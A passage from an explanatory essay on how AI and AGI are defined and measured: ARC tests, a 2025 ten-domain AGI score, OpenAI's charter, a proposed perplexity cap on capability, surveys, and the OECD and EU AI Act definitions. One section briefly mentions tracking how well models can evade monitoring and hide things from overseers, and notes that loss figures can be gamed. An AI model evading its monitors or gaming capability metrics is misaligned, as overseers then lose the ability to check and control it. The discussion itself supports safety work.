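The foundation does not treat a perfect score as AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It uses the tests to measure the remaining gap between machines and people, and plans to release ARC-AGI-4, on inventing new ideas, in early 2027. Replacing each test once machines master it resembles Rich and Knight's definition of AI as the study of things that people currently do better, although Chollet's definition stays the same while the tests change. But as long as nobody can measure priors, the tests can show that a machine still lacks some human ability to learn,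 but not that it has all of them.

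## Human ability as the measure: a 2025 definition of general intelligence

The ARC tests cover one human ability, learning unfamiliar tasks. In October 2025, 33 researchers tried to cover nearly all the others as well in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). They defined artificial general intelligence as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least match those of a well-educated adult, and they scored machines against this standard from 0% to 100%, using the kinds of test that psychologists give people. The group included Yoshua Bengio, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist whose work on human intelligence the definition relies on.

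### Ten abilities, ten points each

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built the theory by giving many people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well, a method called factor analysis. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and short-term memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a picture quickly, at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests given to one person at a time now follow the theory.

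*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities from a table by McGrew. Hendrycks and colleagues left out smell, touch and bodily movement, and arranged the rest into ten domains worth 10 points each. They divided each domain's points among narrower abilities. For example, induction (working out a rule from specific cases) is worth 4 of the 10 points for reasoning.

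| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the five main personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
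| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone met yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Multiply three small numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It gained nothing in long-term memory storage, because neither model could learn something one day and use it the next. Both also scored zero on the 4 points given for retrieving knowledge without making things up. One of the test questions is about Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, which never took place.

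These scores no longer reflect what AI can do. For instance, GPT-5 got no credit for working out unstated rules from feedback, but GPT-6 Astra did this well in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Anyone can score a newer model by hand, because the definition specifies tasks and lets testers use the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues consider this more robust than a fixed set of questions, but scores from different years or testers may not be comparable.

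The definition did not settle the argument it was written for. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived", referring to GPT-6 Astra. Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Marcus then shifted the debate to ten requirements from a bet, although he had helped write a definition himself. Forrester thought several of those requirements described something closer to superintelligence.

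### Two systems that both score 60%

Two systems with the same total score can have very different abilities. For example, one might be moderately good at everything, while the other is excellent with text but cannot see, hear or form lasting memories.

| Domains | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, speed | 6 in each | 10 in each |
| Working memory, memory retrieval | 6 in each | 5 in each |
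| Memory storage, vision, hearing | 6 in each | 0 in each |
| **Total** | **60%** | **60%** |

The total does not help an accountant choose between the two systems. System B would give better tax advice to a client who typed in all the figures, but it could not read a photographed receipt or remember the client a week later. System A could do both but would make more mistakes in the tax return.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes averages that penalise an uneven profile, because a person with an extreme weakness in one ability usually has trouble functioning. One such average takes the square root of each domain's score, averages the roots and squares the result. System A still gets 60%, but B drops to 41% and GPT-5 to 49%. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores before taking a root, penalises unevenness more. A single zero makes the result zero, so B and GPT-5 would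 both score 0%. The proposed measure combines a range of such averages, and GPT-5 scores about 24% on it.

The penalty for unevenness makes more sense for people, who can't borrow someone else's eyes or memory, than for software. An accountant could connect system B to a separate program that reads receipts. Whether to apply the penalty therefore depends on whether the score is meant to describe a mind or predict what a system can do.

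### Are equal weights justified?

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally to prioritize breadth and cover the major areas of cognition. Breadth is a reason not to let one domain dominate, but it does not show that hearing matters as much as reasoning. The weights also depend on how one divides the abilities. McGrew's table lists storing and retrieving long-term memories as one broad ability, while the definition has a separate domain for each. Combining them would leave nine equal domains instead of ten, raising GPT-5's score from 57% to 61% and GPT-4's from 27% to 28%.

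Either way of counting is defensible. A difference of four points matters little for following progress from one model to the next, but it could change the ranking of two systems with similar totals. A score of 57% also does not mean that developers have done 57% of the work needed to reach AGI, because the last few points could be much harder to get than the first.

The top of the scale has a problem too, because a score of 100% is supposed to represent a well-educated adult, but many such adults would not reach it. The sample questions include the shape of the sulphur tetrafluoride molecule, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and an integral. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they include only abilities that well-educated people frequently have, not the combined knowledge of all such people. However, few people may have all of these abilities, even if each one is common. If 80% of well-educated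 adults could pass each domain, and the results were independent, only about 11% would pass all ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the share would be higher, but it could not exceed 80%.

Even so, the standard is more precise than most. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates the definition highly for specifying which people it compares machines with, and for building on a century of experience in testing people.

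### Digit span

That experience may not apply to machines. McCarthy gave the example of digit span, the number of digits someone can repeat back. It correlates with other abilities in children but not in computers. He suggested that it may measure how much information a child can work with at once. He expected a program's IQ test score to be only weakly related to its usefulness, although he thought some of the test problems were good challenges for AI.

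GPT-4's results support him. It got full marks for working memory in text, which includes repeating short sequences of digits and words, but none for on-the-spot reasoning, a combination that would be very unusual in a child.

Psychologists use digit span mainly for what it predicts, and those predictions rest on correlations among people. The same correlations may not hold among machines, which differ from one another in other ways than people do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have argued about "general intelligence" largely without referring to the research on human testing, where the term already has a definition.

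Hendrycks and colleagues partly address this problem by testing many narrow abilities separately, rather than inferring reasoning from digit span or any other ability from a single test. A machine therefore gets only 2 points for all its working memory in text. This prevents the mistake McCarthy warned about, but the same problem remains on a smaller scale. One of their questions is what happens when you drop a glass bottle on concrete. A person's correct answer is a sign of years of handling objects, but a language model may have learned the answer from sentences about broken bottles and might still fail at a similar question that few people have written about.

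The definition also makes it hard to say what a machine should get credit for. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their subject as human-level AI, but they object to relying on general tasks that a system could solve through "compensatory strategies". They want to know whether the system has the underlying abilities that humans have, which is closer to testing for human-like intelligence. Suppose an AI agent writes the name of everyone it meets in a file and reads the file each morning. It can answer questions about yesterday's meetings as well as a human can, but it works like a person with amnesia who keeps a diary, and it is unclear whether this should count as long-term memory.

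Seeing and hearing raise a similar difficulty. The definition leaves out touch and motor skills because it is meant to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors or limbs, but vision and hearing make up a fifth of the score. A well-educated adult who is blind would lose most or all of the 10 points for vision, and nobody would say this person lacked general intelligence.

### Useful work and OpenAI's definition

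OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition still compares machines with people, but by their results at work, regardless of which mental abilities produce them. In that respect it is goal-based, and the goals are economically valuable tasks.

A system could do well by OpenAI's definition and badly by the 2025 definition. One that handled only text could score at most 76%, because it would lose the 20 points for vision and hearing and at least 4 of those for working memory. If it also formed no lasting memories, it could score at most 66%. It might still write software, draft contracts and answer customers' questions better than most people who do these jobs.

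The reverse is also possible. A system that scores 100% would know about as much as a well-educated adult, who cannot do most jobs without further training. It might also need someone to tell it what to do at each step. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the 2025 definition does not state whether performing well when prompted is enough. OpenAI's definition addresses this by requiring systems to be highly autonomous.

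Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their score does not directly predict automation. They say they measure cognitive abilities and leave economically valuable specialised know-how to others. This is a fair reply to the objection that a useful system can score low, because they did not set out to measure usefulness. But it also means that employers and labour ministries should not use the score to forecast which jobs AI will take over.

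OpenAI's definition has its own weakness, which is that the work that counts as economically valuable changes over time, partly because of machines. When a machine does a job cheaply, the price of that job tends to fall, and people move to work that machines cannot yet do. A system could therefore meet the definition one year and fail it a decade later without getting any worse.

### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

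On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become compared with people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gives their reasons for continuing to build AI within limits. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen if a company did not comply.

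For a limit of this kind, Altman and Brockman suggested measuring perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". McCarthy had denied that programs have IQs, because the scale is based on how fast children's abilities develop.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. Before each token, or piece of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose it gave the four tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256. The fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave a probability of 1 to each token that came next would have a perplexity of 1.

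A program could also use these predictions to compress the text. It would need 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits for the four tokens, an average of 2 bits each, which is the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity, 4. Better predictions therefore produce smaller files. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing, and argues that most of what AI developers do is harness the intelligence this training produces. He had suggested perplexity as a shared measure eight days before Altman and Brockman's proposal.

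OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, also called the loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

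### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss figures, called loss an excellent research tool and offered to work on shared measures. He also gave three reasons why loss would be a poor basis for a limit.

His first objection is that developers measure loss after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, so the loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

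| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, but third in capability. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140. Ivanov found a similar pattern in models that anyone can download, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. At a fixed perplexity, the capability of these models rose about half as fast as it did for the best of them overall. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' closed models.

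Kaplan also objected that developers could change the number by adjusting how they train a model or format the evaluation. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test makes the product of the probabilities zero and the perplexity infinite, however capable the model is otherwise. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

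The third objection is that companies under a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns in a post that this "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026).

A limit on perplexity could still be useful despite these problems. Larsen and colleagues make some of the same criticisms but support the proposal as one measure among several, because it would still slow development. Pachocki himself acknowledged that perplexity does not reflect advances outside pretraining and had suggested combining it with other measurements.

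### Does predicting text measure distance from people?

Limiting how far AI may exceed people requires a scale that can measure both. OpenAI measured how well its models predict private code from its own codebase, which was not in their training data. To compare a model with people on this scale, someone would have to test how well programmers predict the same code, token by token. Even then, the comparison would concern a skill that people almost never practise. A model could be far better than any programmer at predicting the next token and still be worse at writing a program that works.

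Anthropic uses its own code for the same purpose, so according to Kaplan the two companies' scores cannot be compared directly, though the slopes of their curves can. Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared set of texts for every company. That would make models comparable with one another but would not show where people belong on the scale.

Text written by people contains a great deal of evidence about human abilities, and a model has to learn much of what the writers knew to predict it well, which is probably why loss and capability have improved together. But the best possible predictor of human text would also predict human mistakes. Given an exam paper by a pupil who often forgets to carry, it should predict some wrong sums, just as Turing's imagined machine would have to make some to pass as human. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts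 what a person would write next, and a model that does this perfectly does not necessarily exceed any person's abilities.

The minimum possible loss is also unknown, which Pachocki listed among the problems with his proposal. Loss cannot fall to zero because some of what people write is unpredictable even to an ideal reader. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 might therefore be a small part of the improvement still possible or nearly all of it.

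The score designed by Hendrycks and colleagues has the opposite limitation. Its maximum, 100%, is the ability of a well-educated adult, so a system slightly better than that adult in every domain would get the same score as one that was vastly better. So neither measure can show how far a machine exceeds people.

Companies may not need such a measure to decide when to stop. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Kaplan wants to track models' overall capability, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. Researchers don't need to score the intelligence of a model or its overseers to test whether the model can hide something from them.

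## Which definitions researchers, policy documents and the public use

Hendrycks and colleagues chose their definition carefully because they wanted to build a test, but most people who use the term "artificial intelligence" have never had to choose one. In 2019, Krafft and colleagues concluded that AI researchers tend to use goal-based definitions, while policy documents tend to use human-based ones. They worried that this difference leads policymakers to neglect systems already in use.

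### Two surveys of AI researchers

The team ran its surveys in May and July 2019. In the first, 98 AI researchers saw pictures and descriptions of six technologies and rated on a seven-point scale whether each was based on AI. They received no definition of AI.

| Technology | What it does | Researchers who agreed that it is AI |
|---|---|---|
| Siri | Answers spoken questions on Apple devices | 93% |
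| Automated licence plate reader | Reads number plates from camera images | 80% |
| Booking photo comparison software | Compares a suspect's picture with jail photographs | 74% |
| Roomba | Vacuums floors without supervision | 60% |
| Forward-looking infrared camera | Forms an image from heat | 11% |
| Binoculars | Magnify distant objects | 0% |

Researchers disagreed most about the Roomba, which is odd if they think of AI as Russell and Norvig do. It has sensors, moves by itself and pursues a goal, so it is a more obvious agent than a licence plate reader, which only turns a picture into text. The researchers must have also considered something else, perhaps how hard the task is or whether the machine learned to do it from examples.

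Survey participants could then write their own definition of AI, and 18 did. Two members of the team sorted these definitions into the four-cell grid, and 13 (72%) fell under ideal thinking or ideal behaviour, the goal-based half.

In the second survey, 86 researchers chose between four example definitions, one from each cell, and picked the cell they thought most important for characterising AI. On each question, about two thirds preferred the goal-based half (65% and 66%). The team repeated the two surveys with 108 and 44 researchers reached through social media and personal contacts, and the written definitions again leaned towards goals.

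The research itself leans much further that way. In *That's AI?*, Sweeney (2003) found that only 27 of the 996 works she counted were directly consistent with building machines that behave like humans. She put 987 works in the ideal row, including at least 18 of those 27. Sweeney thought that people most commonly expected AI to produce machines that behave like humans, and she argued that the gap between this expectation and the work researchers do makes it hard to measure the field's progress. Some researchers seem to share the expectation, since about a third of those in Krafft and colleagues' second survey preferred a human-based definition.

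### Definitions in policy documents

For the comparison, Krafft and colleagues used an inventory of 83 AI ethics and policy documents kept by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation. They analysed the 40 that were in English and mentioned artificial intelligence in the title. Governments, campaign groups and companies such as Microsoft published them between 2017 and 2019.

Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it. The team found that 57% of the definitions in the other 25 were human-based. A UK House of Commons committee, for example, described AI as software that helps "to simulate elements of human behaviour such as learning, reasoning and classification".

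To check its own judgement, the team also counted how many definitions contained the word "human": 28% of the researchers' definitions and 62% of those in policy documents. This method is objective but crude. The AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, gave all four cells of the grid as its definition, so it counts as using the word even though half of the definition is about rationality. Microsoft's phrase "much as people do" makes the comparison without using the word.

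More recent policy documents have similar gaps. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by committees in US states, found that definitions of AI varied considerably. Some reports had no definition, and only a few distinguished generative AI from AI in general. Bender argues that the term is hard to define because people keep applying it to different things, and that a discussion can become incoherent without a working definition.

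### Problems with the comparison

The 72% figure comes from 18 people who answered an optional question. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be about 49% to 88%. The two people who sorted the definitions initially agreed on only 56% of them and settled the rest by discussion. Some of their disagreements may have been about thinking versus behaving, which would not affect the 72%, but any about human versus ideal would affect it.

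The second survey is better evidence because more researchers took part and they did the classifying themselves. If all 86 answered, the interval is about 55% to 74%. However, they chose between four examples, and may have been responding to an example's wording rather than the type it represents.

It is also unclear how the team calculated its percentages for policy documents. Twenty-five documents gave a definition, but 14 out of 25 is 56% and 15 is 60%, so neither gives 57%. Thirteen out of 23 is 57%, so the team may have left out two cases on which its three coders all disagreed. But no count out of 25 or 23 gives the 62% for the word "human". If the count was 13 out of 23, moving two definitions to the other category would turn the human-based majority into a minority.

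The team recruited researchers mostly through two international mailing lists and others at universities. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitations. In the first survey, 195 people opened the link and 103 finished. The team found that participants' gender and ethnicity were fairly similar to estimates for the field, but this does not show that their opinions were typical.

A more basic problem is that the two groups were writing for different readers. The researchers were answering other academics' survey about AI, whereas policy documents have to explain AI to people who may know nothing about it. Comparing AI with human abilities is an easy way to do that. The same researcher might write a goal-based definition for colleagues and a human-based one for a parliamentary committee. The study therefore gives reasonable evidence that AI researchers preferred goal-based definitions in 2019,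 but weaker evidence that policymakers thought about AI differently.

### What researchers mean by "intelligence"

In a larger survey, *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers which of ten criteria were relevant to how they used the word "intelligence" itself. They received complete answers from 303 people in fields including language processing, machine learning and neuroscience.

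| Criterion | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Generalisation | 86% |
| Adaptability | 83% |
| Reasoning | 83% |
| Acquiring knowledge | 79% |
| Problem solving | 74% |
| Planning | 70% |
| Perception | 63% |
| Achieving goals | 55% |
| Interacting with an environment | 45% |
| Having a body | 23% |

Achieving goals ranked eighth of the ten criteria, but this does not show that respondents rejected goal-based definitions. The survey described that criterion as "accomplishing defined objectives and optimizing for specific tasks", which a chess engine does. Legg and Hutter require success in a wide range of environments, which is closer to what the survey called generalisation and adaptability. Those two were the pair that respondents were most likely to choose together, and they are what Wang and Chollet emphasise. The ten criteria did not include resemblance to people, so the results do not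 measure how many researchers hold a human-based view.

Many people who began the survey stopped after the questions about their background. Højer and colleagues took this as a sign that even researchers interested in intelligence struggle to specify what they mean by it.

Only 29% of respondents agreed that the language models of the time were intelligent. Students agreed most often, at about 56%, while about 77% of senior researchers disagreed. When respondents went through a list of animals and machines, language models ranked between ants and amoebas. The 16% who wanted to create intelligent technology were more likely than the others to think it already existed.

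Højer and colleagues collected these answers between November 2024 and January 2025, so they are a poor guide to opinion about current systems. More than half of the respondents said that language models lacked generalisation. They were doubtful about every way of testing intelligence, but the most popular, with 37%, was a test of generalisation, for which Højer and colleagues give ARC as an example. Models have since done very well on the ARC tests, so the respondents' criteria for intelligence are probably less out of date than their judgement that language models lacked generalisation.

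### Dictionaries and the public

Oxford University Press's online dictionary defined AI as the theory and development of computer systems that can perform tasks "normally requiring human intelligence", such as speech recognition and translation. Like Minsky's definition, this one is based on human intelligence. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal gave a nearly identical definition to the 1,078 people in the UK they surveyed for *Scary Robots* before asking about their hopes and fears about AI.

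But first they asked people who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 people who answered, 42% mentioned computers doing something like thinking, learning or making decisions, and 25% mentioned robots. About 12% included a hope or a fear, and one wrote, "Computers doing things instead of people. I hate it".

Cave and colleagues counted the first group's answers as plausible and considered the robot answers less accurate, because many robots are not very intelligent and AI does not need a body. They suggested that people who picture robots may worry about armed machines rather than biased software. Still, "robots" is a fair example of AI, though a poor definition, because a robot that perceives its surroundings and acts on them is a standard case of what Russell and Norvig call an agent.

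Chatbots have given people a new picture of AI. In *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025), the second most common way a sample of Americans defined AI was as a human-like companion that imitates people by holding conversations or giving emotional support. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng (2025) collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans and found that they became 34% more human-like over 12 months. The anxiety that Cave and colleagues found has persisted. In the UK government's regular survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, people say they now understand AI better, but they still commonly use words like "scary" and "worry" about it.

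If people understand "AI" differently, a survey question about it measures several opinions at once. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compared two waves of a survey and acknowledges that a shift in what people take AI to be may explain part of the change it found. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025) criticises research that treats AI as a single thing instead of asking about particular uses.

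Giving respondents a definition helps only if the definition is good. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, defined AI as computer systems that, without explicit human instructions, do tasks or make decisions that "usually require a human to do them". Unlike the dictionary definition, this one does not mention intelligence, so it could include a car park barrier that decides whether to let a driver out.

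### Experiments on the term "AI"

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) tested whether the name of a system changes what people think of it. In their first experiment, each of 397 people saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "robot" or "computer program", with no description of the system. People attributed more human-like qualities, such as intentions, to "artificial intelligence" than to most of the other terms. They also considered it more capable than an algorithm or an automated system, and less controllable than a computer program.

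The participants then compared the system with a person on 13 tasks, from forecasting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The term used for the system made no significant difference to these comparisons. Langer and colleagues suggested that explicitly comparing the system with a person may have led participants to read every term as "not a human".

In the second experiment, 622 people read about decisions at work. In one version, a system assigned maintenance jobs in a factory, and in the other it evaluated call-centre staff from recordings. Overall, participants thought the decision fairer when the system was called an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". They also trusted the system more under either of those names, and even when it was called a "robot". But the effect depended on the task. The "sophisticated statistical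 model" got the best ratings of any system for evaluating staff and the worst for assigning jobs.

The experiment partly repeated an earlier one, which had found no significant difference in trust between a human manager and an algorithm that assigned work. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot". When they called it "artificial intelligence", or used any of the three other terms, participants trusted it significantly less than the manager. The choice of term could therefore determine whether a replication confirmed the earlier result.

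A change in wording has much less effect when people have more to read. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got a version that described the models in human terms, such as a sentence about how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the others got a version that referred to the mechanisms behind the models. A separate group read articles warning of catastrophe. The team had 815 responses after excluding people who failed a reading test.

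In the combined results for both technologies, the evidence favoured human-like wording having little or no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including who is to blame for harm and whether people might lose control of AI. It was inconclusive on the other measure. The alarming articles, however, made readers more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that safety testing works. These readers also used more human-like language about AI afterwards.

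Hou and colleagues measured opinions straight after one reading session, so small effects could still build up over years. But their result is compatible with that of Langer and colleagues. People who know only a system's name have to judge it by that name, but after reading several pages they can judge it by what they have learned.

A label saying that AI produced something is also different, because it tells the reader where the text came from. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested such a label on 3,861 people, using a news article about a proposed policy. The label made the article seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy, but did not change support for it.

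### Do human-based definitions distract from systems in use?

Krafft and colleagues argued that definitions based on human-like abilities apply mostly to hypothetical technologies, so policymakers who use them may pay too much attention to the future and too little to existing systems. In the first survey, 82% of the researchers considered economic inequality a relevant issue for AI and 83% considered oppression and discrimination relevant, but only 42% considered a threat to humanity's existence relevant. Many also connected the photo comparison software and Siri with discrimination. These answers show that researchers saw problems with existing systems, but not that a definition led anyone to overlook those problems. The study also did not measure what policymakers paid attention to.

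Whether a definition is human-based or goal-based does not determine whether it covers existing systems. The Alan Turing Institute's human-based definition includes number plate readers, because reading a number plate requires intelligence when a person does it. The House of Commons committee gave its human-based definition in a report on algorithms that organisations were already using in decision-making. Goal-based definitions can also lead people to think about the future. Russell starts from a goal-based definition when he warns about machines that pursue the wrong objective, and his warnings are largely about machines more capable than today's.

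The argument is strongest against definitions that require a machine to think or behave like a person in general. In 2019, almost nothing in use met that standard. Since then, language models have passed for people in conversation and learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most human testers, so a definition that refers to human ability no longer covers mainly hypothetical machines. It could instead lead officials to concentrate on chatbots because they seem human, and to overlook less humanlike systems such as licence plate readers. The city employees who did not consider plate readers to be AI made that mistake before modern chatbots existed.

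Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the second half of the argument, that concern about the future reduces concern about the present. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they report three experiments with 10,800 people in the US and the UK. One group read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result at the edge of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this result. All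 four groups thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that individual people can worry about both, but weaker evidence about governments, which have limited staff and money and may have to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of describing AI in human terms, makes the same distinction and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential policy agendas can make well-documented harms less visible.

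None of these experiments tested the first half of the argument, which concerns the definition itself. Langer and colleagues varied the name of a system, Hou and colleagues varied the style of an article, and Hoes and Gilardi varied the subject of an article. A direct test would give one group of officials a human-based definition and another group a goal-based one. It would then show both groups the same list of technologies and ask which of them a new rule should cover and how they would divide an inspection budget.

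## The OECD and European Union definitions

Krafft and colleagues favoured a goal-based policy definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that adopted a set of principles for AI in May 2019. American law uses similar wording. The European Union's AI Act, the first comprehensive law on AI, takes its definition almost word for word from a version that OECD countries approved in 2023.

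### What the OECD changed

The table compares the two versions and gives the reasons that the OECD published for each change.

| 2019 | 2023 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "for a given set of human-defined objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | People do not program every objective directly |
| "make" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Input, including rules and data, has an important role |
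| "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | To make clear that generative AI is included |
| "influencing real or virtual environments" | "that can influence physical or virtual environments" | Virtual environments are real too |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems continue to change while in use |

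The 2019 wording seemed to require that people define a system's objectives. People do this for a chess program, but less clearly for ChatGPT, one of the OECD's examples. ChatGPT acquired its objectives partly by imitating text that people wrote and partly from people's feedback on its answers. Another example is a self-driving car programmed to obey traffic rules but not programmed with their purpose, which is to protect lives. The change matters because a law based on the old wording might not have covered a machine with an objective that nobody chose.

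Under the OECD's very broad explanation, a system "infers" how to generate outputs when it processes input through a model and its algorithms to compute an output. An image classifier does this when it passes the pixels of a photograph through a neural network to produce a label. It is hard to think of a program that clearly does not infer in this sense, since even a pocket calculator processes its input through an algorithm. This breadth did little harm in a set of voluntary principles, but the EU later relied on the same word to separate AI from other software.

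The OECD regards content, such as text and images, as technically a kind of prediction, recommendation or decision, so in its view adding "content" only clarified the definition. Fernandez Llorca, Gomez and colleagues, who compared drafts of the EU law, argue that a definition listing content as an output already captures generative AI. Adding "such as" may prove more useful than adding "content", because it turned the complete list of outputs in the 2019 version into a list of examples in the 2023 version. A system that produces something new should therefore not require another revision.

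### The EU drafts of 2018 and 2021

The EU began with the definition in the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), which described AI as systems that analyse their environment and act to achieve goals. This definition appears under ideal behaviour in the four-cell grid. The document's examples ranged from spam filters and search engines to drones. The definition relied on the word "intelligent" without explaining it, but this hardly mattered in a document mainly about investment.

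The Commission dropped the word when it proposed the AI Act in 2021. Software now counted as AI if it could generate outputs for objectives that people had defined, and if its developers had used at least one technique from an annex, *Artificial Intelligence Techniques and Approaches*. The annex had three groups:

- machine learning
- approaches based on logic and encoded knowledge, including expert systems
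- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

The draft listed content among the outputs two years before the OECD did. Its main problem was the third group, because much ordinary software uses statistics or searches for the best option. Stanford HAI's *The European Commission's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) reported concerns that the definition was too broad and might also leave loopholes for companies. A list of techniques can have both faults because it includes harmless uses of old methods and leaves out methods nobody has invented yet.

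In a revised version of his 2019 paper, *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the lawyer Jonas Schuett called the term AI in the draft an "empty shell" because the list of techniques and a separate list of high-risk uses determined what the law would regulate. A reader who looked only at the definition might wrongly conclude that the law would regulate every use of Bayesian statistics.

Negotiators disagreed about whether to count logistic regression as AI. Logistic regression is a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. An amendment to the draft, recorded in Parltrack's *Activities of Gianna GANCIA related to 2021/0106(COD)*, a page on a member of the European Parliament, would have distinguished AI from logistic regression and other methods that are as easy to explain. But Poretschkin (2026) reports in *When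 Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* that a compromise draft from the Council, which represents the member states, moved the techniques from the annex to two recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose) and named logistic regression as machine learning. The final law's definition neither lists techniques nor mentions logistic regression, so the negotiators left the question open.

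### The seven elements of Article 3(1)

The final definition is in Article 3(1) of the AI Act and has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divides it into seven elements:

1. The system is machine-based. This includes quantum computers, and even biological systems if they can compute.
2. It works with some degree of autonomy. A program that needs a person to type in data qualifies if it then produces an output by itself.
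3. It may adapt after deployment, by learning while in use. The word "may" makes this element optional.
4. It has explicit or implicit objectives, which can differ from the purpose for which someone uses it.
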